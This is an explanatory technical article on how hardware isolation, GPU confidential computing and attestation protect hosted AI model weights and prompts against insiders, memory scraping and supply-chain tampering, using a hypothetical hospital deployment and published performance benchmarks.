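# Insider access, memory scraping and supply-chain tampering in hosted AI: what hardware isolation stops and what it leaves open

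## Who can reach a hosted model, and what there is to steal or change

Hardware isolation, which vendors sell as confidential computing, is protection that a processor or accelerator enforces on a running program so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter it. It matters for hosted AI models, which run on data-centre servers and answer requests over a network, because their users, and often their owners, do not control those servers. Without this protection, anyone who controls the servers, or steals the credentials of someone who does, can read what users send, copy the model, or change the software that produces the answers.

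The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, distinguishes data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in the middle of a computation). Common products have long encrypted the first two. Data in use is harder to encrypt because a language model multiplies numbers that represent the text by numbers that make up the model, and it ordinarily needs both in readable form. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, judged it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. So every hosted service has somewhere that the prompt and the model are both readable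 at the same time, and their security depends heavily on who can reach that place.

### The parties, and a hospital as an example

A hosted model involves three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and wants them kept secret. The data owner sends prompts and receives outputs. The operator runs the servers and may be a cloud company, a data centre or a customer's own IT staff.

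In a hypothetical case, a hospital sends patient records to a language model with 70 billion parameters and gets back summaries for its doctors. A software company trained the model and runs it on GPUs (the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI) rented from a cloud provider. The hospital is the data owner, the software company is the model owner, and the cloud provider is the operator.

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes a parameter. A 10 Gbit/s network link carries 1.25 GB a second, so a thief could copy out the whole model in about 112 seconds. Using only 1% of the link to avoid notice, the thief would need a little over three hours.

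Prompts are small by comparison, since a record of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) is perhaps 16 kilobytes of text. But the model also builds a KV cache, which stores intermediate values for the text it has processed. Suppose the model has 80 layers and keeps, for each token in each layer, 16 lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each. The cache then takes about 330 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for the whole record. The model computes these values from the prompt, so the cache needs the same secrecy as the prompt.

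The parties' interests conflict. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture, a published blueprint for running proprietary models on machines that the customer controls, describes the usual arrangements as compromises. If the software company offers its model only through its own cloud interface, the weights stay safe but the hospital has to send its records out. If the company hands over the weights, the records stay in the hospital but any administrator there can copy the model. The operator also needs protection, because a tenant's workload may contain malicious code that attacks the host, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out. NVIDIA claims that hardware isolation protects both the weights and the records, but it also sells the hardware, so the claim needs checking against each kind of attack.

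Who is most exposed depends on who runs the machines. If the hospital moved the model into its own server room, its IT department would become the operator and the software company would be the exposed party. Large services now split these roles too. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in 2026 that it would run some of its AI features on Google's servers while keeping control of the software.

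### One request through a service without isolation

Follow one patient record through the hospital's service as most companies would build it today.

1. The hospital's computer encrypts the record with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, and sends it off. Nobody on the network in between can read it.
2. At the edge of the data centre a load balancer, the machine that distributes requests among servers, ends the TLS connection. It holds the private key for that connection, and the prompt now lies readable in its memory. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of the company's own AI service, mentions the risk that such a machine ends up logging thousands of requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session.
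3. The prompt goes on to a virtual machine on a GPU server. The inference program there splits it into tokens and keeps text and tokens in main memory. Beneath the virtual machine runs the hypervisor, the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read all of that memory. According to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud provider can do this "without any restrictions".
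4. The tokens cross to the GPUs, which already hold the weights. Weights, KV cache and freshly generated tokens now sit side by side in GPU memory, all readable.
5. A busy service spreads the work over several servers, and then intermediate results and pieces of the KV cache cross the internal network. vLLM's *Security* page, from the manual of an open-source inference program, warns that this traffic is "insecure by default" and belongs on an isolated network.
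6. The summary travels back the same way and is readable at the same places. The application may also write both the record and the summary to a log, where they outlast the request.

The software company had uploaded the weights earlier as an encrypted file. When the virtual machine started, it fetched a decryption key from a key service, which stores keys and releases them under a policy. It then decrypted the file in main memory and copied the result to the GPUs. The key, only 32 bytes long for a common cipher, is therefore as valuable an asset as the 140 GB of weights it decrypts.

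An attacker may not need access to the server's memory to steal a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case in which someone takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies their encryption key, edits that key's access policy and decrypts the file.

The hospital can't check any of this from outside. Apple notes that security researchers generally can't verify a service's promise not to log prompts, and that a later software version may add logging that accidentally captures them. The trade outlet Converge Digest reported that Apple's scale ranks services of this kind at Level 0, the lowest level, because they "rely largely on policy-based protections".

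### Three families of attack, two kinds of loss

Insider access means holding privileges that the service itself issued, whether as an administrator, a support engineer or a criminal with a stolen administrator account. Apple singles out the remote shells that engineers use in emergencies, known as break-glass access, as exceptionally difficult to limit while in use. Even without malice, an engineer who rescues data from a failing server can copy patient records along with everything else. Ransomware groups seek administrator credentials because they give such broad access.

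In memory scraping, an attacker reads data while it is in use. The attacker may do this through the hypervisor, malware with full rights on the host, or a debugging tool. Someone with physical access to the server can also attach a device to the wires between processor and memory.

In supply-chain tampering, the attacker alters something before the service loads or runs it, and never has to log in. The target can be anything the service depends on, such as a software library, the machine that builds the programs, the weights file, or a processor on its way to the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", since code injected there ends up where the service decrypts weights and prompts.

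These families overlap. An administrator who dumps a virtual machine's memory is using insider access to scrape memory. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. Revoking an account doesn't remove malware from the hypervisor, and encrypting memory doesn't stop an engineer who is allowed to edit the key policy. ANSSI instead sorts attackers by position (another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, the manufacturer and its suppliers), which highlights a route that is easy to miss. Another customer of the same cloud starts with no privileges over the hospital's virtual machine, but may gain an administrator's powers by breaking out of their own virtual machine into the host.

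The victims lose either secrecy or integrity. Secrecy is lost when someone reads or copies what they shouldn't, and the loss is permanent. The hospital cannot recall a leaked record, and anyone who has copied the weights can run the model anywhere. Even a stolen encrypted copy has some value, because the thief can store it until the key leaks or the cipher breaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as "harvest now, decrypt later".

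Loss of integrity means someone has changed the code, the weights, the prompt or the answer. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could harm the patient more than a leaked record would, and an attacker could cause the omission without reading anything. Either loss can also lead to the other, as when altered code sends every prompt to an outside address. Encryption alone protects only secrecy, so an attacker who cannot read a block of encrypted memory may still be able to overwrite it or restore an older version.

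### What isolation puts in the way

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates. Code runs and data is held there in readable form, while software outside it, including the hypervisor, can access at most ciphertext. A confidential virtual machine is an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The host is everything else on the physical server.

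Isolation is of little use to the hospital unless the hospital can tell what software is running inside the TEE. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the software loaded into the TEE, and changing a single byte of that software changes the hash. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what the TEE is running, which a remote party checks. The software company can therefore set its key service to release the key to the model weights only to a TEE with the approved measurement, and the hospital can withhold its records until it has made the same check.

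The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by running the program inside a hardware-enforced TEE that a remote party can check through attestation. The TEE has to give some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in it, or alter the code. Keeping the code secret is optional, and ANSSI explains that one can't count on it because the processor needs a readable program to start from. The weights therefore can't be included in the software image that starts the confidential virtual machine, and have to be sent encrypted after attestation succeeds.

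The consortium insists on hardware because a breach in any layer of a computer can defeat the protections in the layers above it. An operating system can keep one program from reading another's memory, but the hypervisor runs below the operating system and can bypass that protection. If the chip enforces the isolation instead, the hospital no longer has to trust the host's software or the people who administer it.

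The trusted computing base stays on the list. It consists of all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It is smaller than before, but for the hospital it still includes the processor and GPUs with their firmware, and the operating system, drivers and inference program inside the confidential virtual machine. According to ANSSI, cloud providers often insert their own code there, typically the firmware that boots the virtual machine, and customers frequently cannot inspect it.

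### How much the makers promise

The consortium aims to make it so hard for a platform's owner or operator to get at the contents of a TEE that trying is no longer "economically or logically viable". It says that absolute security does not exist, and that states and some academic institutions may judge what is viable differently from other attackers. For example, an administrator curious about a celebrity's file will probably give up if reading it takes special equipment and weeks of work, but a foreign intelligence service that wants the model's weights may well persist.

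The consortium's scope includes attacks by host software, on the attestation protocol and on the cryptography. It also includes basic physical attacks, such as pulling out memory chips to read them or monitoring the memory bus, and crude hardware tampering, such as adding a debugging port. It excludes taking a chip apart under an electron microscope and sabotage at the processor's factory. The consortium admits that coverage of integrity attacks, including the replay of old data, varies from chip to chip.

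Vendors differ from the consortium on which attacks are in scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement concerned researchers who had tapped the memory traffic of its server processors with an interposer, a small circuit board between processor and memory. Intel said such attacks remain out of scope, so a buyer who reads only the consortium's paper would expect more protection than Intel offers.

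NVIDIA states its limits fairly explicitly in *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of the 2026 reference architecture. The claims and exclusions below come from that chapter and are arranged by what is at stake.

| At stake | NVIDIA claims protection against | NVIDIA excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | A host administrator reading the confidential virtual machine's memory | Side channels (leaks through timing, access patterns or power use); physical attack |
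| Weights on disk | An attacker copying unencrypted weights from storage | |
| Keys | Extraction from a virtual machine's standard secret stores | A compromised administrator of attestation or key release |
| Software inside the confidential virtual machine | Standard debugging and administrative tools attached from outside | A malicious image from the model provider; vulnerable inference code; an application that logs prompts |
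| Availability | | Powering off, blocking the network, refusing to launch |

This is a vendor's description of its design, not a test result. Even if the description is accurate, the design does not cover many supply-chain attacks or the insiders who run the key service. The vendor also qualifies its general promise that privileged staff should not be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory with the words "through normal platform control".

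That qualifier largely explains why ANSSI judges the same kind of technology much more harshly. NVIDIA considers an administrator who uses the ordinary tools of the job, but ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks on the protection itself. It tells users who face such an administrator to choose a provider they trust or to run their own hardware. ANSSI still recommends switching the feature on where it is available, because it makes it harder for an administrator to read memory directly.

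Apple seems to have reached a similar view for its service on Google's machines. It does not rely solely on confidential computing there, includes the host's software in the trusted computing base, and keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware to guard against supply-chain attacks.

### Why the operator can always switch it off

Sources agree that hardware isolation does not protect availability. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao exclude denial of service by the host from their threat model. The host still creates, pauses and destroys the confidential virtual machine, and it can withhold processor time, memory or network bandwidth at any moment.

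An operator can still halt a workload protected by hardware isolation, because the hypervisor has to share out one physical machine among many workloads. Isolation stops the hypervisor from reading them, but the hypervisor still decides how much memory and processing time each one gets, as an article in ACM Queue describes. An administrator who cannot read a chip's memory can also cut its electricity. Where Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers, does the scheduling, the operator can delete the workload, bar its server from taking new work or block its network, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for that setting.

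A provider that cannot read the hospital's records could still suddenly stop the summaries. The hospital's usual defences are a contract and a second supplier. Isolation can also add points of failure. If the software company keeps its key service away from the cloud provider so that the provider cannot reach the keys, the summaries depend on two infrastructures and the link between them. ANSSI warns that if any one of these fails, the whole system fails.

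## How isolated memory defeats an administrator's memory dump

On an ordinary server, an administrator who can pause or delete a virtual machine can also copy everything in its memory. The tools for this have legitimate uses, such as analysing a crash or moving a workload to another machine.

### Scraping an unprotected host

The simplest tool is the process dump, a copy of a running program's memory that the operating system writes to a file so developers can work out why the program failed. On a typical Linux host, each virtual machine runs as a single process, so a dump of that process contains all of the virtual machine's memory. In the hospital's case, the file would include the patient record as readable text, any weights still waiting to move to the GPUs, and probably the key to the weights file.

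A snapshot yields the same data. The hypervisor saves the virtual machine's memory and processor state to disk so that the machine can resume later, and the copy may remain in a backup system long after the hospital's request has finished. A debugger attaches to a running process and reads only the addresses its user picks, so it may need to copy only a few kilobytes. It can also change memory, so it threatens integrity as well as secrecy.

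An administrator can also reach memory through attached devices. Network cards, disks and GPUs read and write main memory without going through the processor, because this is faster. Whoever controls the host controls the settings that determine which pages each device can reach.

The weights and the KV cache spend most of their time in GPU memory, which the host can also read. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the isolation features of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain that when those features are off, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. In *CloakLM* (2026), Jain, Go and Mahajan report that an attacker needed about 45 seconds to extract a 48 GB model over PCIe from an unprotected server. At that rate, the hospital's 140 GB model would take a little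 over two minutes.

Finally, an attacker may read data that another program left in memory. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPUs have a small, fast working area called local memory, and the affected GPUs did not clear it between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there. The researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The attacker needed permission to run programs on the same GPU, but not administrator rights.

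Apple fixed LeftoverLocals in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm and Imagination issued fixes for some products, and AMD announced a mode that clears the memory between programs, though an administrator has to switch it on. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. The flaw is therefore mostly a past problem for the hospital's service, but it shows why isolation has to include erasing memory as well as restricting access to it.

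### Access control and encryption in the processor

Confidential VMs rely on two separate defences in the processor. Access control determines which software may use a page of memory, and encryption means that an attacker who reaches the stored bits anyway gets only ciphertext.

AMD's access control uses a Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for each page of memory (typically 4 kilobytes). The entry records which virtual machine (VM) owns the page and the address that VM uses for it. If host software tries to write to a page that belongs to a confidential VM, the processor checks the entry and blocks the write. The processor also detects when a hypervisor swaps two of the VM's pages, because the recorded addresses no longer match.

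This table doesn't stop the host from reading, so on many SEV-SNP machines an administrator's dump runs without an error, but the file contains ciphertext where the guest's private memory should be. AMD's newer server processors can also hide the ciphertext.

Intel TDX prevents the hypervisor from directly editing the page tables for a virtual machine's private memory. These tables translate the machine's addresses into physical locations, so whoever edits them can redirect the machine to different memory. A small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, maintains them, and the hypervisor can only request changes. The processor also marks private memory with an ownership bit. Host software that reads a marked location gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext.

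As for encryption, each confidential VM has its own temporary key, which the host never sees. An AES engine (AES is the standard cipher) in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. In simplified form:

C = E(K, address, P)

Here P is a 16-byte block of readable data, K is the virtual machine's key, *address* is the block's physical location, and C is the ciphertext written to memory. Because the formula includes the address, the same data stored in two places produces two different ciphertexts, so an observer can't search memory for repeated blocks.

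The encryption formula, C = E(K, a, P), contains no counter or random value, so if the confidential VM writes the same plaintext P to the same address *a* under the same key K, it produces the same ciphertext C each time. Suppose a block holds a patient's allergy status, and an observer sees its ciphertext go from X to Y and back to X. They know that the status changed and then changed back, but not what it was, unless they can work out from some other event what X stands for.

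Because of the same omission, the encryption doesn't guarantee that data is current. If someone puts yesterday's ciphertext back at the same address, the processor decrypts it correctly into yesterday's data, because nothing in the formula depends on time. A counter for every block would solve both problems, but the processor would have to store the counters safely and check them on each access, which takes up memory and slows the machine down.

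Access control keeps the host from writing old encrypted blocks back to memory, which encryption alone does not prevent. On AMD's processors, the host can still read the memory, but encryption ensures that it sees only ciphertext. Flaws that disable the access checks, and devices that tap the memory bus, are dangerous because they leave only one of these two protections in place.

### The protected path to the GPU

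A confidential VM must still exchange data with devices that its processor does not protect. It can encrypt data before sending it to a disk or network card, which then handles only ciphertext. But a GPU has to compute on readable data, so NVIDIA extended the isolation to the GPU itself, starting with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to Gu and colleagues, the hospital's request would take roughly this route on the H100.

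1. Before the GPU accepts work, its driver inside the confidential VM and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. The host passes their messages along but can't compute the secret from them. Both sides derive session keys from it, 44 in total on an H100, with separate keys for different engines and directions.
2. The confidential VM decrypts the weights file in its private memory. It then encrypts the weights again, piece by piece, with a session key and places each piece in a staging buffer, also known as a bounce buffer. This is ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
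3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches each piece, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
4. The tokens of the patient record follow the same route, as does the program code that the GPU will run.
5. The GPU computes on readable data. Once one of its compute engines has touched the protected region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious GPU program can't simply copy the weights to an open area.
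6. The copy engine encrypts the summary's tokens and returns them through the staging buffer.
7. When the driver frees GPU memory, a security processor on the chip overwrites it. On a reset the chip deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

The encryption on this route includes a counter, which each channel increases after every message. The same token sent twice therefore produces two different ciphertexts, and a replayed message fails the integrity check. This guarantees freshness for data in transit to the GPU, a protection that data in main memory lacks.

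Outsiders can only partly check that this works. Gu and colleagues could instrument NVIDIA's open-source drivers, but the CUDA library, which moves weights and prompts, is closed-source. They inferred steps 2 to 4 for that data from the keys CUDA requests and the encryption functions it calls, and rated the security of that path as unknown. A later measurement supports their inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB off a newer B200 GPU and recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. This is consistent with all of the copied data arriving encrypted, but matching volumes don't prove that every sensitive byte did.

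Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall that blocks access to the GPU's registers. They wrote a program that reads a 16 MB register area from the host four bytes at a time, as an attacker might. With isolation off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA hasn't published what those fields do, and the researchers want it to.

The researchers also found that the headers of the command queue between driver and GPU stay readable in shared memory, and a hostile host might change them to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The signal that reports the end of a memory wipe is also unprotected, so the host could tamper with it. Neither weakness exposes the weights or prompts to an administrator. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

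Debugging tools would undo much of this protection if they kept working. Asad and Grunseid describe how, when isolation is on, NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU programs and the GPU restricts fine-grained timers, since exact timings can reveal what a program is processing. The software company's engineers lose these tools too, and have to diagnose a slow service from the processor's side. Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU into a debug mode for some of their tests, so a remote party that checks the GPU before sending keys should confirm that this mode is off.

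### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, includes the B100 and B200. It encrypts the links between GPUs, which Hopper left open. Summaries often say it also encrypts everything else Hopper left open, but that is premature for PCIe and doubtful for the GPU's main memory.

The two generations still work alike over PCIe. NVIDIA's white paper on them describes both staging buffers and direct access, in which the GPU would reach the confidential VM's memory over a hardware-encrypted link. But Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, report that both generations supported only staging buffers at that point. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid were still measuring staging buffers in June 2026, using driver 595.

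A large model has to be split across several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper's first isolated mode gave a confidential VM one GPU. A later mode assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential VM, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other tenant's VM shares those links, so the omission matters mainly if someone can tap them. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

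Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory inside the GPU's package that hold the weights and the KV cache. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt this memory and the B100 does. Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted. Jain and colleagues maintain that on both generations NVIDIA controls access to the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted.

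None of these papers tested this on a Blackwell chip. Chrapek and colleagues had no isolated B100 available, and Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given and measured only the overhead they add. NVIDIA's release notes state that one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its memory chips, but those chips are outside the processor package, while the B200's HBM is inside it. Until NVIDIA states that the B200 also encrypts its memory traffic, a cautious buyer should assume that only access control protects its HBM.

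Encrypting the data in GPU memory makes little difference to an administrator's memory dump, because the dump is a software request that the GPU's firewall blocks either way. Encryption matters against someone who can open the package and probe the memory, an attack that Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

NVIDIA has since extended its claims to whole racks. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain that includes 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. This is the vendor's description, and the studies of Hopper and Blackwell do not cover this system.

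The evidence for comparable isolation on other makers' accelerators is much weaker. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues called NVIDIA's the only isolated accelerator entering use on a large scale. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for other kinds of AI chip, including Graphcore's IPU, but the hospital can't rent a research design. Intel and AMD are both building ways for a confidential VM to admit outside devices under a common industry standard, so it could admit other makers' accelerators too. As of late 2026, though, the detailed security and performance studies that independent researchers have published are of NVIDIA's GPUs.

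A customer can also run a model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel server processors, whose main memory is encrypted. For a 7-billion-parameter model and small batches of requests, an isolated GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the isolated processor. The processor's cost advantage shrank quickly with longer prompts and disappeared at a batch size of 128, so it would be a poor fit for the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model and 4,000-token records.

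### What the protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown from isolation range from nothing measurable to almost 40%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single-GPU server from Google Cloud and ran two models with isolation off and on. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did the same on their own machine with eight B200s. The table shows some of their results as changes in throughput relative to the unprotected run.

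| Model and hardware | Load | Tokens per second, off → on | Time to first token, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one H100 (Wang and colleagues) | 10 requests a second | 1,459 → 1,239 (−15.0%) | 280 → 341 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 (Wang and colleagues) | 5 requests a second | 994 → 820 (−17.5%) | 395 → 504 s |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 64 requests at once | 11,137 → 6,805 (−38.9%) | 259 → 409 ms |
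| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 64 requests at once | 2,637 → 2,592 (−1.7%) | 1,421 → 1,454 ms |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, 256-token answers (Asad and Grunseid) | 32 requests at once | 1,701 → 1,456 (−14.4%) | – |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, 2,048-token answers (Asad and Grunseid) | 32 requests at once | 2,586 → 2,493 (−3.6%) | – |

Wang and colleagues themselves give the drops on the H100 as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower, confidential figure.

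Most of the several minutes to first token in the table were probably spent in a queue. That test sent the server ten Mistral requests a second. In a separate test, where each new request started only when an earlier one had finished, the unprotected server peaked at about 1.5 a second. The increases in time to first token, 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen, are therefore a poor guide to what a doctor would notice on a server with capacity to spare. In the separate test, the median time for a complete Mistral answer rose by 12 to 16%.

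Chrapek and colleagues found a smaller penalty on the H100, where throughput fell by 4 to 8% with Llama 2 7B. They used a different cloud, processor and model, and none of the papers shows which of these differences explains the gap.

The B200 study is more useful for finding the cause. GPU arithmetic was hardly slower with isolation on. The delays came from communication, first of all from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. A command took 3.45 microseconds without isolation and 15.7 with it, about 12 microseconds more. This gives a simple estimate:

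extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the software issued about 185 commands per step. At 12 extra microseconds per command, each step should take about 2.2 milliseconds longer. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Twelve microseconds is a minimum, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 with all eight GPUs in use. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a long sequence of commands and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

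The worst result in the table has a second cause. SGLang, the inference program in that test, normally copies finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step. With isolation on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap in either mode, so isolation did not slow it in this way. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made some related changes, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU showed no measurable performance loss in most tests and a 6.5% loss in the worst. In June 2026 that change was not yet standard in the common inference programs, so a customer who installs them as shipped may well see a loss like the worst one in the table.

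With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18% and made small transfers about four times slower. GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt. A long answer spreads that slowdown over more tokens, which is why the penalty for MiniMax-M2.7 fell as its answers got longer. The hospital sends long records and wants short summaries, so if its model runs on several GPUs, it should plan for a penalty closer to 14% than to 3%. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the penalty for 2,048-token answers, to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the throughput.

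PCIe transfers become far slower because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB a second in different tests, against 51.6 without isolation. Over one link, the hospital's 140 GB of weights would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. That delay occurs only at start-up, but a service that moves KV caches out to main memory to make room would be delayed repeatedly, by at least 0.13 seconds each time it moved the 1.3 GB cache of one patient record. NVIDIA advises operators to install version 3.5.0 or newer of the OpenSSL encryption library, which makes better use of the processor and helps most with staging buffers.

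NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" in its own tests of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. The B200 results suggest that overheads can be this low, but only with tuned software and a suitable load. For an H100, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic.

### Scrambling the weights without isolation

Many services run on hardware without isolation, or include one machine that lacks it. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for such cases. This software layer for the inference program vLLM leaves the weights readable but scatters them, so a thief who copies raw GPU memory would still have to work out how the pieces fit together.

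Inference programs normally store a model's layers in order, in large contiguous blocks, which makes a raw copy of memory easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, spreads each one over non-adjacent 2 MB pages of GPU memory, and can reshuffle the pages while the service runs. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

CloakLM's protection assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers can be trusted. It is designed against an outsider, such as another machine on the same network or someone with a device on the PCIe link, who can see raw bytes but not the table that records where each piece went. A hostile administrator can read that table, so CloakLM gives no protection against the main attacker in this section, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

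In tests on L40S GPUs, CloakLM cut the share of memory in continuous stretches from 91% to 2% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, the testers could rebuild models of up to 11 GB from a memory dump in about eight hours by trying different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. Copying 48 GB over PCIe took more than eight minutes with CloakLM, instead of 45 seconds.

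The researchers lacked the equipment to tap a PCIe link, so they emulated the attack, using a small image-type binary classifier instead of a language model. The stolen copy's accuracy dropped from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Answers were no slower, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about two and a half minutes for the hospital's model.

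These results assume a thief who tries page orders more or less blindly. Each 2 MB page still holds about a million readable weights, and a cleverer thief might use their statistical patterns to work out which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues did not test that, and they describe their aim as making theft harder rather than preventing it. The scrambling is also designed for weights. Shuffling pages does nothing to hide a 16 KB patient record, because the whole record fits easily inside one page.

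### The control that blocks each method

With hardware isolation on and working as designed, each way of scraping memory from the host runs into a specific control.

| Method | Control that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Process dump on the host | On Intel, the ownership bit, which makes the read return a fixed value; on AMD, memory encryption, which leaves only ciphertext in the file |
| Snapshot by the hypervisor | The same controls, since the hypervisor never has the key to the guest's memory |
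| Debugger on the host | The same controls for reading; AMD's Reverse Map Table or Intel's TDX module and ownership bit against changes to private memory |
| Reads by an attached device | Access rules that keep devices out of private memory and leave them the staging buffers, where sensitive data is encrypted |
| Reads of GPU memory from the host | The GPU's PCIe firewall around the Compute Protected Region |
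| Reads by another GPU over NVLink | A similar firewall on the NVLink side |
| GPU profilers and performance counters | NVIDIA's restrictions on tracing and timers in isolated mode |
| Data left for the GPU's next user | Overwriting of freed memory, and deletion of keys and a full wipe on reset |

These controls don't stop a memory dump taken from inside the confidential VM. The processor treats all software running there as trusted, so an engineer with a login, or a crash reporter the software company forgot to remove, can write the same readable file as on an ordinary server. The only defence is to start the VM from an image that contains no such login or tool, and the hospital has to be able to check that the VM is running that image.

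## How a server proves what it is running before it receives the keys

Every message that the hospital or the software company gets from the server passes through a host that may be hostile. Attestation still works because the processor signs its report with a key that the host doesn't have. ANSSI advises cryptographically tying the decryption of sensitive data to attestation.

### From power-on to a decrypted model

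Suppose the software company starts a new confidential VM for the hospital's summaries. The encrypted 140 GB weights file is in cloud storage, and a key service holds K, the 32-byte key that decrypts it. The steps below combine the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the processor and GPU attestation described in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for running AI workloads in confidential VMs.

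1. Each stage of the boot process hashes the next one before starting it, which engineers call measured boot. The hashes typically go into a register that software can extend but can't overwrite: M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". An altered kernel changes the final value of M, and nothing that runs later can change it back.
2. The VM generates a key pair in its private memory, a public key pk and a private key sk. It then contacts the key service, which replies with a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
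3. The VM asks the processor for a report and passes along the nonce and pk, usually hashed together. The hardware copies this value into the report without interpreting it. In simplified form the report is R = Sign(AK, [M, firmware version, debug setting, H(nonce ‖ pk)]), where AK is the processor's attestation key. AMD's security firmware signs the report itself. On Intel's processors, the TDX module produces the report and a separate isolated program, the Quoting Enclave, signs it.
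4. The VM challenges the GPU with another nonce. The GPU returns its own signed report, using an attestation key that it derives each time it boots and certifies with a permanent identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns the identity key into the chip during manufacture, and only one security processor on the GPU can use it.
5. The verifier follows the certificates for both attestation keys up to the chip makers' root certificates. It also checks whether the maker has revoked any of them, for which NVIDIA runs an online service.
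6. The verifier compares the reports with approved values. M must be on the software company's list, the firmware must be recent enough, and debugging must be off. For the GPU, NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for each driver and firmware version, and every value in the report has to match one of them.
7. The key service encrypts K to the public key from the report and sends Enc(pk, K). The host forwards this message but can't decrypt it, because sk has never left the VM's private memory. The VM recovers K, decrypts the weights and moves them to the GPU over the encrypted path.

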